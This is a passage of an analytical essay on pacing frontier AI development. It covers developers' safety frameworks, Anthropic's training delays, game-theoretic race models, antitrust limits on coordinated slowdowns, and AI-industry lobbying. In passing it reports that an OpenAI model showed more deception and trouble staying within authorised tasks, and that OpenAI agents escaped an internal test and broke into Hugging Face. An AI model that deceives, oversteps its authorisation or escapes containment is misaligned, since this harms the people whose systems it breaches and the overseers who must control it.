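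Amodei acknowledges another drawback of the theory. Anthropic has most influence when it leads the field, but building leading models also speeds the field up. Mowshowitz therefore thinks Anthropic draws its competitors into two races at once, one on safety and one towards superintelligence. There is some evidence of acceleration. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR's researchers think much of the increase came from AI doing part of the work.

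A researcher could test the theory by listing expensive safety practices, recording when each developer adopted them, and checking whether competitors followed Anthropic before a law or scandal gave them another reason to. It would be hard to find out what those competitors would have done anyway. The Future of Life Institute's July grades show that the industry hasn't converged on high standards, but not whether the low-scoring developers would have done worse without Anthropic.

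Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with employee-like access, could provide a better test of Amodei's influence on other developers. Anthropic committed to them on its own in September and has since brought in METR, SecureBio and Accenture. If OpenAI and Google did the same, Amodei could fairly claim some credit, although a White House accord has recommended similar steps to the whole industry. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all agreed with Amodei on the day in September when he called for the industry to pace itself. Their public agreement is weaker evidence because it required nothing of them.

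### What the safety frameworks promise

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards a model must have. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability in an area such as hacking needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly has "critical capability levels" that call for tighter security and stronger limits on use. A company may still release a model that reaches a threshold, as OpenAI did in November with GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had rated Critical for hacking.

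OpenAI also left itself a way to loosen its rules. It wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

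If a competitor releases a model that helps anyone break into computers, criminals will use it, and OpenAI's filters will prevent few attacks while still annoying honest customers. Weakening the filters may then do little extra harm. This scenario is plausible, since Constantin reports that in October Anthropic said a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched its Mythos models at exploiting software flaws.

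The reasoning behind the clause works much better for misuse than for accidents. A criminal needs only one unprotected model, so a second adds little risk. But a competitor's badly controlled agents don't make OpenAI's agents any safer, and two companies with weak controls create roughly twice the risk of an accident that one does. The clause also ties a developer's standards to those of its least careful competitor. If that competitor cuts its safeguards again, OpenAI can cut its own again and still have slightly stronger ones. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, at a time when it is losing sales to the competitor.

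Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that whether it followed its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a hostile anonymous essay, says that Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. The essay says that in February 2026 the company replaced this promise with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that it publishes and grades itself against.

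Yet Anthropic delayed training nine months later, when it apparently no longer had a rule that required it to. Mowshowitz had concluded from its October filing that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators but would not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did. The delay proved him wrong within five weeks. The frameworks are a poor guide to what a company will do, because it can rewrite them when they become burdensome and can also be more careful than they require.

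### How much have developers given up?

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the *Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If customers waited four weeks longer for a model that would have raised sales by a tenth, OpenAI lost about $540 million in sales.

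This was real restraint, but it was also good business, because companies don't want to buy an agent that deceives them and does things they haven't authorised. California had also been investigating OpenAI since the Hugging Face break-in, and another escape would have strengthened the state's case. The episode shows that a developer will hold back a model with visible faults. It is weaker evidence that a developer would hold back a model that works well for customers but endangers everyone else.

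Anthropic's earlier restraint is harder to explain as quality control. It had its Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei said the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If general release would have raised sales by a tenth, the wait cost roughly $1 billion. The cost may have been lower, because Anthropic was short of computers and might have struggled to serve the models to everyone.

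On 30 November Amodei announced several further measures:

- Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests.
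- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making AI more capable.

Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capability teams to safety-related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). If the training delay makes the finished model six weeks late, it costs nearly $800 million on the one-tenth assumption. If it sets back the company's whole growth by six weeks, it costs about $2.8 billion for every $17 billion of quarterly revenue. Investors did not seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. But ABC News doesn't give a reason for the rise, and one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence of what investors thought about the delay.

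The effect on AI progress may be much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development with a mathematical model. By this estimate, the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every seventeen days of delay, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers would keep working during the delay, so they could begin the training run in January with better methods than they had in November.

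One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, wondered whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public announcement. A real pause could be useful even if it didn't slow AI much, because six weeks of work on security could stop someone from stealing the models' weights.

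The 14-day wait sounds less impressive but would probably slow AI more, because it applies to every new frontier model. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects that full automation of that research would come about two weeks later than it otherwise would, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. He stresses that these figures are very uncertain. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same mathematical model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found a 37-day delay for superintelligence, so their result does not independently support his.

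In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) used simpler arithmetic and reached a higher figure, 84 days. He assumed that six more generations of models would bring AI beyond human control and that all progress would stop during each wait. Progress would in fact continue, because researchers could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even 84 days is far less than the extra "year or two" that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the danger.

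Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days and lets an agency extend the period. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and of white-collar work by three and a half to five. Häggström thinks Anthropic should adopt the longer wait regardless of what its competitors do. Amodei argues that six weeks is already "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and he has not offered to wait 60 days alone.

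## When would competing developers slow down without a regulator?

Competing developers can restrain one another without a regulator, but only if they think a disaster is likely enough to threaten their own profits and can see quickly when a rival speeds up. In September 2026 the heads of the largest American AI companies said they wanted to slow down. But the voluntary accord that six AI and chip companies signed later that month set no limit on speed, and American competition law may stop the companies from agreeing on one.

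### Two firms and a safety threshold

Two firms that care only about profit may slow down if a disaster would ruin both. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows when they would, using a model in which each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (racing). If time is measured in years, a firm that races for a year gains one unit of capability.

Safety research, which neither firm controls, raises a safety threshold by g units a year, where g is between zero and one. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard is the rate at which disasters occur, so a hazard of 0.1 a year means about a 9.5 per cent chance of disaster within a year. Pacing means advancing at g units a year, which keeps a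 firm level with the threshold.

A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB). Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers its profit at rate β. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together. The firms discount future profits at a rate r.

Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.5, β is 0.3, g is 0.5 and r is 0.3, and that the hazard doesn't depend on how far the leader is above the threshold. If both firms start level at the threshold and race, their profits grow at a rate of 0.2 a year, and each firm is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.2 + hazard), or 1/(0.1 + hazard), times its current yearly profit. If both pace, profits grow at half that rate with no hazard, and each firm is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1), or 5, times its current yearly profit.

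| Hazard per year | Chance of disaster in a year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.2% | 9.8 | 5 | Racing |
| 0.05 | 4.9% | 6.7 | 5 | Racing |
| 0.10 | 9.5% | 5.0 | 5 | Either |
| 0.15 | 13.9% | 4.0 | 5 | Either |
| 0.40 | 33.0% | 2.0 | 5 | Pacing |

Pacing lowers the firms' growth by 0.1 a year but avoids the hazard, so it is worthwhile once the hazard reaches 0.1. In general, this cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β). Below the cutoff, permanent pacing cannot last even if both firms promise it, because either firm could start racing and get at least the value of a joint race, whatever the other did.

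### Why both firms may race when both would rather pace

An equilibrium is a pair of plans that neither firm can improve on by changing only its own plan. With a hazard of 0.15, it is an equilibrium for both firms to pace, but also for both to race, even though each firm is worth 5 if both pace and 4 if both race.

Suppose the firms are equally far along and one expects the other to race whatever happens. If the first firm slows to half speed, its rival still passes the threshold, so the danger is just as great, and the first firm loses business to its rival. Slowing down would leave it worth only 2, so it races too.

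Only a firm in the lead can reduce the danger alone, because the hazard depends on the more capable firm. A leader at the threshold, with a racing rival well behind, would give up half a unit of capability by going at half speed for a year. This would lower its later profits by about 22 per cent but avoid one year of danger. At a hazard of 0.15, that year carries a 14 per cent chance of disaster, so slowing down isn't worth it. At 0.25, the chance is 22 per cent and the leader breaks even.

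That is the paper's second cutoff, (1 − g)α. Above it, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does. Between 0.1 and 0.25, the result depends on what each firm expects of the other. Both can slow down if each threatens to race permanently once the other starts racing. The threat is believable because, in this range, racing is the best response to a rival that races.

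Firms that have already passed the threshold face a harder choice, because they must stop completely while safety catches up. In the example, two evenly matched firms facing a hazard of 0.15 would wait only if safety needed less than about a year to catch up, and at a hazard of 0.25 they would wait up to about two years. They keep racing if the wait would be longer, so an industry that starts worrying about safety late may find restraint unprofitable.

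When safety research moves faster, firms give up less growth by keeping to its speed. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, pacing would benefit them once the hazard reached 0.04, instead of 0.1. A government that wants companies to slow down could therefore start by funding safety research, although the real threshold is much harder to locate than the one in the model.

### Is the danger great enough to make firms slow down?

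A hazard of 0.1 a year is high. The highest figure in the Delphi study, 21.5 per cent over about five years, works out at just under 0.05 a year. At that level the two firms in the example would race. Many of the catastrophes in that study would leave AI companies in business, so the hazard of the firms being put out of business is lower still. The hypothetical developer in the earlier liability example faced a yearly risk of 0.2 per cent. If both firms faced that risk, racing would be worth almost twice as much to them as pacing.

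Other forecasts are much higher. The AI Futures Project's example of a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe over an 18-month race implies an average hazard of about 0.9 a year, far above both cutoffs. So whether developers would slow down depends heavily on which forecast they believe. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms agree on the danger, but real developers disagree. A company that puts the hazard at 0.05 will probably keep racing even if its competitor puts it at 0.3.

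Like the developer in the liability example, the firms in the model ignore everyone else's losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms could sustain pacing more easily if they counted some of the harm to society. But a regulator that counted all of that harm would still want a slower pace at hazard levels where the firms would race.

### Hidden models make restraint harder

The basic model assumes that each firm can see the other's capability at all times, but companies keep new AI models in-house before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between development and deployment, during which a rival cannot see the new AI model. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds.

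In the example with a hazard of 0.15, pacing lasts only if the delay is shorter than about 22 months. At 0.11, the limit is four months. If the hazard is above the second cutoff, restraint is worthwhile whatever the rival does, so pacing can last with any delay. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models about four months before it made them generally available, so the delays that matter in the example are plausible.

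This version of the model understates the danger of hidden AI models because it assumes they create no risk until the firm deploys them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from an internal test, so a rival's unreleased model may be dangerous as well as hard to see.

Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by revealing progress before a release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms might benefit from admitting them. But the evaluators would have to tell the public or the rival what they found, because a confidential report to the company's own board would not reassure the rival.

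### What happens with more than two developers?

Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, and no others can enter. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) allows more than two. In its model, each developer chooses once how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The race starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Developers that finish sooner are more likely to win a commercial prize, and a catastrophe caused by any developer ruins them all.

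When three developers race, each puts half of its computing power into capability research, the race takes 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. A common rule that maximised the developers' joint payoff would cut capability research to 0.06 per cent of computing power, which is close to a ban. The race would then take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 per cent. If the rule could delay the finish by no more than a year, the chance would still be 47 per cent.

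Gan took the 75 per cent and the 18 months from the AI Futures Project and adjusted the strength of competition until racing developers chose the assumed speed. His results therefore show how strong competition would have to be to explain that speed, not that developers will race this fast. A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard by about 0.083. Impatience accounts for 0.0025 of this. Another 0.005 arises because each developer counts only a third of the hazard its own research adds. The remaining 0.075 comes from the chance of losing the prize. A common rule removes the last two parts, because nobody falls behind when everyone slows equally.

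Whether developers slow down depends heavily on how many there are. In the model, two developers would put 11 per cent of their computing power into capability research, with a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe. Four would put in 95 per cent, the maximum allowed, with an 81 per cent chance. A newcomer could therefore cause two existing developers to stop holding back.

One careful developer among three achieves much less than a common rule. If that developer cut its capability research almost to zero, the other two would reduce theirs only from 50 per cent to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as if the same limit applied to everyone. This result is discouraging for Anthropic, which delayed training its next model in November without waiting for its competitors.

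Gan finds one other way to slow the race. If developers published every capability finding immediately, no developer could get ahead, and each would have reason to choose the pace they would set jointly. But publication would also give the findings to foreign rivals, which his model leaves out, and to criminals.

### Why other models are more pessimistic

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman presented a simpler race, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. Each team has a level of capability and decides once how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level, from zero to one, is the chance that it avoids disaster.

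Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, full safety would require giving up 1 unit of capability, and one team leads by 0.3 units. Suppose also that losing is worth nothing to either team. The leader can choose a safety level of only 0.3 without risking its lead, because the other team will drop all its precautions if that lets it win. The chance of disaster is then 70 per cent, and it would be 100 per cent if the teams were level.

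In Armstrong's model, knowing about a rival can do harm, because a team that finds a competitor close behind has to cut safety. Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion because their firms can respond to each other over time, so a firm that sees its rival slow down can slow down too. Armstrong's teams move only once, so they can't reward restraint or punish a breach. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) studied a case in which developers don't fully know one another's capabilities when they decide how much to invest in safety.

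Continuous adjustment seems closer to how AI companies behave, since they release models every few months and watch one another closely. But it is unrealistic if one breakthrough decides the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes such a race, in which the winner gains a large advantage. A developer that expects its rival to cause the same catastrophe anyway is no safer coming second, so it races however bad the catastrophe would be.

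Besides mathematical models, there is a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more at first, but it built up a risk to the player that could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Participants' choices depended on early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as on attitudes to risk. The risk fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment doesn't test whether people would slow down to avoid a shared disaster. The players also had no shareholders or computing costs to consider.

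### The call to slow down in September 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic said that it expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, as *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) recounts. This conditional offer is close to the strategy that sustains pacing between the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. An earlier appeal without such conditions failed in 2023, when tens of thousands of people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking all developers to stop training for six months, and no developer stopped.

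Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) makes a more detailed case for slowing down. Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about alignment from the weak models of the time. He says he changed his mind because AI had been speeding up AI research considerably since about the summer, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

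His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer admits them, as Anthropic committed to do on its own, to check its training as well as its finished models.
- **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
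- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). They were already under pressure from the open letter that employees of frontier companies published in July. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that, a few days before the endorsements, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused them of "gambling with our lives".

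The companies gave up nothing by making the endorsements, but Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that this is a reason to dismiss the endorsements only if the hazard is below the first cutoff, where each company gains by racing whatever it has said. Between the two cutoffs, each company wants to slow down if it expects the others to, so a public promise may change what they all do. The endorsements would be more convincing if the companies had named a speed and a way to check it.

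The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September, lets each company choose how fast to develop AI. It is voluntary and has no penalties. Gan describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. In Gan's model, making developers spend more on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe, but they offset part of the benefit by racing faster. If every developer in the model raised its safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, that chance would fall from 75 to 54 per cent.

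### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm, an approach known as the rule of reason. They condemn a few kinds regardless of their benefits, and agreements to limit output are a classic example. Felstead warns that a court could see a joint pause in development as one of these.

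Courts might not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once argued that competitive bidding would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might be more lenient about AI because a catastrophe would mostly harm people outside any transaction, but a company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation and possible triple damages.

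Felstead compares several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low because the companies have no agreement. A formal agreement to pause together is the riskiest version. As an intermediate option, each company could sign a separate contract with a shared auditor that runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a formal agreement, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's products.

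Companies would want a formal agreement to include notification, inspections and penalties to prevent cheating. Those terms would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model avoid this problem because they pace without an agreement, each watching the other and responding. Real companies that were already pacing could perhaps do the same. Companies that were racing would find it much harder to start pacing together without first discussing it.

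Amodei acknowledged the problem in his essay and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

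On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over an alleged agreement to slow down. Their case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies on public statements and press reports. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They say a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they want triple damages and an order to stop it. They don't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

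The public endorsements look like weak evidence of an agreement, since they didn't commit anyone to a particular pace. Lehane's confirmation of private talks may be more useful to the plaintiffs, depending on what the companies discussed. Even a weak lawsuit could discourage the conversations that would help companies stop racing. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

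Antitrust law may restrict joint safety work less than the debate over a waiver implies. In Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a practising lawyer argues that existing law already offers several routes for such work. Gan points to Justice Department guidance that applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and work on technical standards. Those routes seem better suited to shared tests than to a joint limit on the pace of development.

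### Does coordination protect the companies that are already ahead?

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law. Three days after Amodei's essay, he said, speaking for himself, that companies seeking both an antitrust exemption and regulation were asking for barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to the title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics outside the government agreed. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks.

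It is reasonable to suspect that an agreement among developers to slow down is meant to raise their profits. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model pay nothing to develop AI, but real developers spend billions of dollars on it. Even if AI posed no danger, they might gain from agreeing to spend less on research while charging the same prices. A judge or official who saw only the agreement would struggle to tell whether it was meant to improve safety or to save money.

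But a slowdown alone is a poor way to keep competitors out. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the leader slows down, the firm behind keeps racing until it catches up. Incumbents that slowed down would similarly give newcomers and Chinese companies time to close the gap. They would be much safer from competition if they also got a licensing rule that newcomers found expensive to meet. Ferguson's objection is therefore strongest against a slowdown combined with licensing, which is what he described, and weaker against a speed limit that applies only to the most capable models.

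Congress could offer a narrower antitrust exemption than the companies wanted. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that earlier in the year, at one stage of negotiations over the annual defence bill, senators had secured a limited exemption in it. An exemption would make it legal for companies to talk, but it wouldn't make them slow down or bind a company that refused to join an agreement.

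Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring frontier developers to stop when their models reach specified levels of capability. Obeying a law isn't a conspiracy, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. A law could also bind newcomers and companies that think the danger is small, which a voluntary truce can't. OpenAI had taken a similar position on who should decide. It wrote in *a blueprint for a federal framework* in June that democratic processes should set the pace of AI, rather than any single lab, company or special interest group.

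## How do developers influence the rules that bind them?

Even if legislators set the pace of AI development, as OpenAI says they should, developers will try to influence the laws. Developers lobby, supply expertise, hire former officials, offer voluntary pledges and, with their investors, fund election campaigns. The election spending achieved little in the November 2026 midterms. Opposing individual bills seems to have worked better, because California and New York ended up with much lighter laws than the bills companies first opposed.

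### Why a small industry can outweigh the public

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. They can do this because the gains from a rule go to a few companies, while the costs are spread across everyone else. Suppose a weaker safety rule would save four developers a total of $1 billion a year, and the added risk would cost each of 250 million adults $8 a year. The public would lose twice what the developers gained. But each developer would have $250 million a year at stake, enough to justify a permanent lobbying staff in Washington, while few people would spend an afternoon opposing the change to save $8.

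Stigler was thinking mainly of companies that use strict rules to keep competitors out, but later researchers also count rules that are too weak as regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, a company that lobbies for a law that serves the public interest isn't engaging in capture. Capture is also hard to prove, because people must first agree on what the public interest is, and the experts interviewed for the paper named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

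### How influence works

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence on US policy. Companies set the agenda when they steer debate towards some problems and away from others, for instance by warning that regulation would make the US lose an arms race with China. The interviews also covered direct advocacy (13 interviews), influence over academic research (10), companies' control of information (9), the status of technical experts and executives (7), and influence over the media (7).

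Expertise gives companies an advantage even when everything they tell officials is true. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know far more than their opponents. Staff also move between government and industry. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Companies can also publish voluntary safety policies before legislators act, and experts worried that these policies would set the terms of later laws.

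Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak regulation, or none, than about strict rules that protect large companies. Only three interviews covered the use of AI policy against competitors, and one of those experts thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run costs a billion dollars. Another said developers had no reason to seek such barriers because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully. That argument no longer holds for a company with revenue of $17 billion a quarter. The study records what a small group of experts believed, so it can't show how much any channel changed a law.

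*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) measures one channel of influence directly, by analysing 2,664 public comments that companies, universities and others sent to federal agencies in 40 AI-related consultations. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. This suggests that companies were not overwhelming officials with technical evidence.

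Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that industry captures regulators through public comments alone. This seems right, but counting citations doesn't show whose evidence officials believed, and it misses private meetings. Comments may also be a weak way to change a rule. They cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Companies that want to change a rule may therefore prefer to talk to legislators.

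### From SB 1047 to the transparency laws

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down and hire outside auditors, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue them over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle frontier safety. Anthropic asked legislators to reduce enforcement before any harm had happened and to drop a proposed new regulator. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, although it would have applied to his own company, xAI.

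Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which mainly requires transparency. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and they may not punish whistleblowers. The law has no shutdown or audit requirement. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with California's rules if they had signed up to similar federal or European ones.

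New York followed a similar course. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to SB 53, then signed it in December. The New York law is stricter than California's in one respect, since it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the final version. Illinois has its own transparency law, SB 315.

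Large developers have thus mostly resisted rules that could stop a release or make them pay for a disaster, and they have accepted rules that require them to publish and report. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees had suggested that a large company may accept such rules because it wants the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) similarly describes technology companies promoting their own internal practices as industry standards.

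Transparency laws can still be useful. Incident reports give a state information that companies might otherwise withhold, as OpenAI allegedly did when California investigated it. It is also unclear how much of the weakening the companies caused. Newsom and Hochul had their own reasons to protect a growing industry, and some independent researchers also opposed SB 1047.

### One federal rulebook

Many companies would prefer a single federal law that overrides state laws. Their complaint is reasonable, since a developer with customers in every state could face fifty different sets of rules. But Congress can preempt state laws with or without setting a federal standard to replace them. The ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025 included no comparable federal safety rules.

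In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He couldn't abolish those laws by order, so companies still needed Congress to preempt them. The drafts legislators negotiated in 2026 would have combined preemption with at least some federal rules. A good test of a company's motives is whether it would accept a federal law at least as strict as the state laws it wants to replace, since a company that objects only to having many different rules should accept such a law.

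### Who paid for what

Some developers have quickly increased their lobbying in Washington. OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly as much as in earlier years. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among the subjects Anthropic lobbied on.

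Lobbying spending rose again in the third quarter, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The older companies' totals include lobbying on many subjects besides AI, so they overstate what those companies spent on AI rules.

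Far more money went to elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the midterms. Much of it went to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of the candidates. Two networks of these committees dominated. The table uses figures from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, two pages of a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The Public First figures predate election day.

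| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main known backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($50 million together); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna ($25 million together) | Anthropic ($20 million to the parent nonprofit); Anthropic staff ($3.2 million) |
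| Election spending | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |
| Share spent supporting Republicans | 50% | 28% |
| Share spent supporting Democrats | 28% | 67% |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8.2 million against him | $13.2 million for him |

Neither network simply represents a company. The Brockmans gave their own money, so their gifts don't prove what OpenAI wants. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its gift could not pay for election work. The gift can still pay for the nonprofit's other work, which leaves more of other donors' money for campaigns. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026) reports that Meta's own committees had spent $1.9 million by late June.

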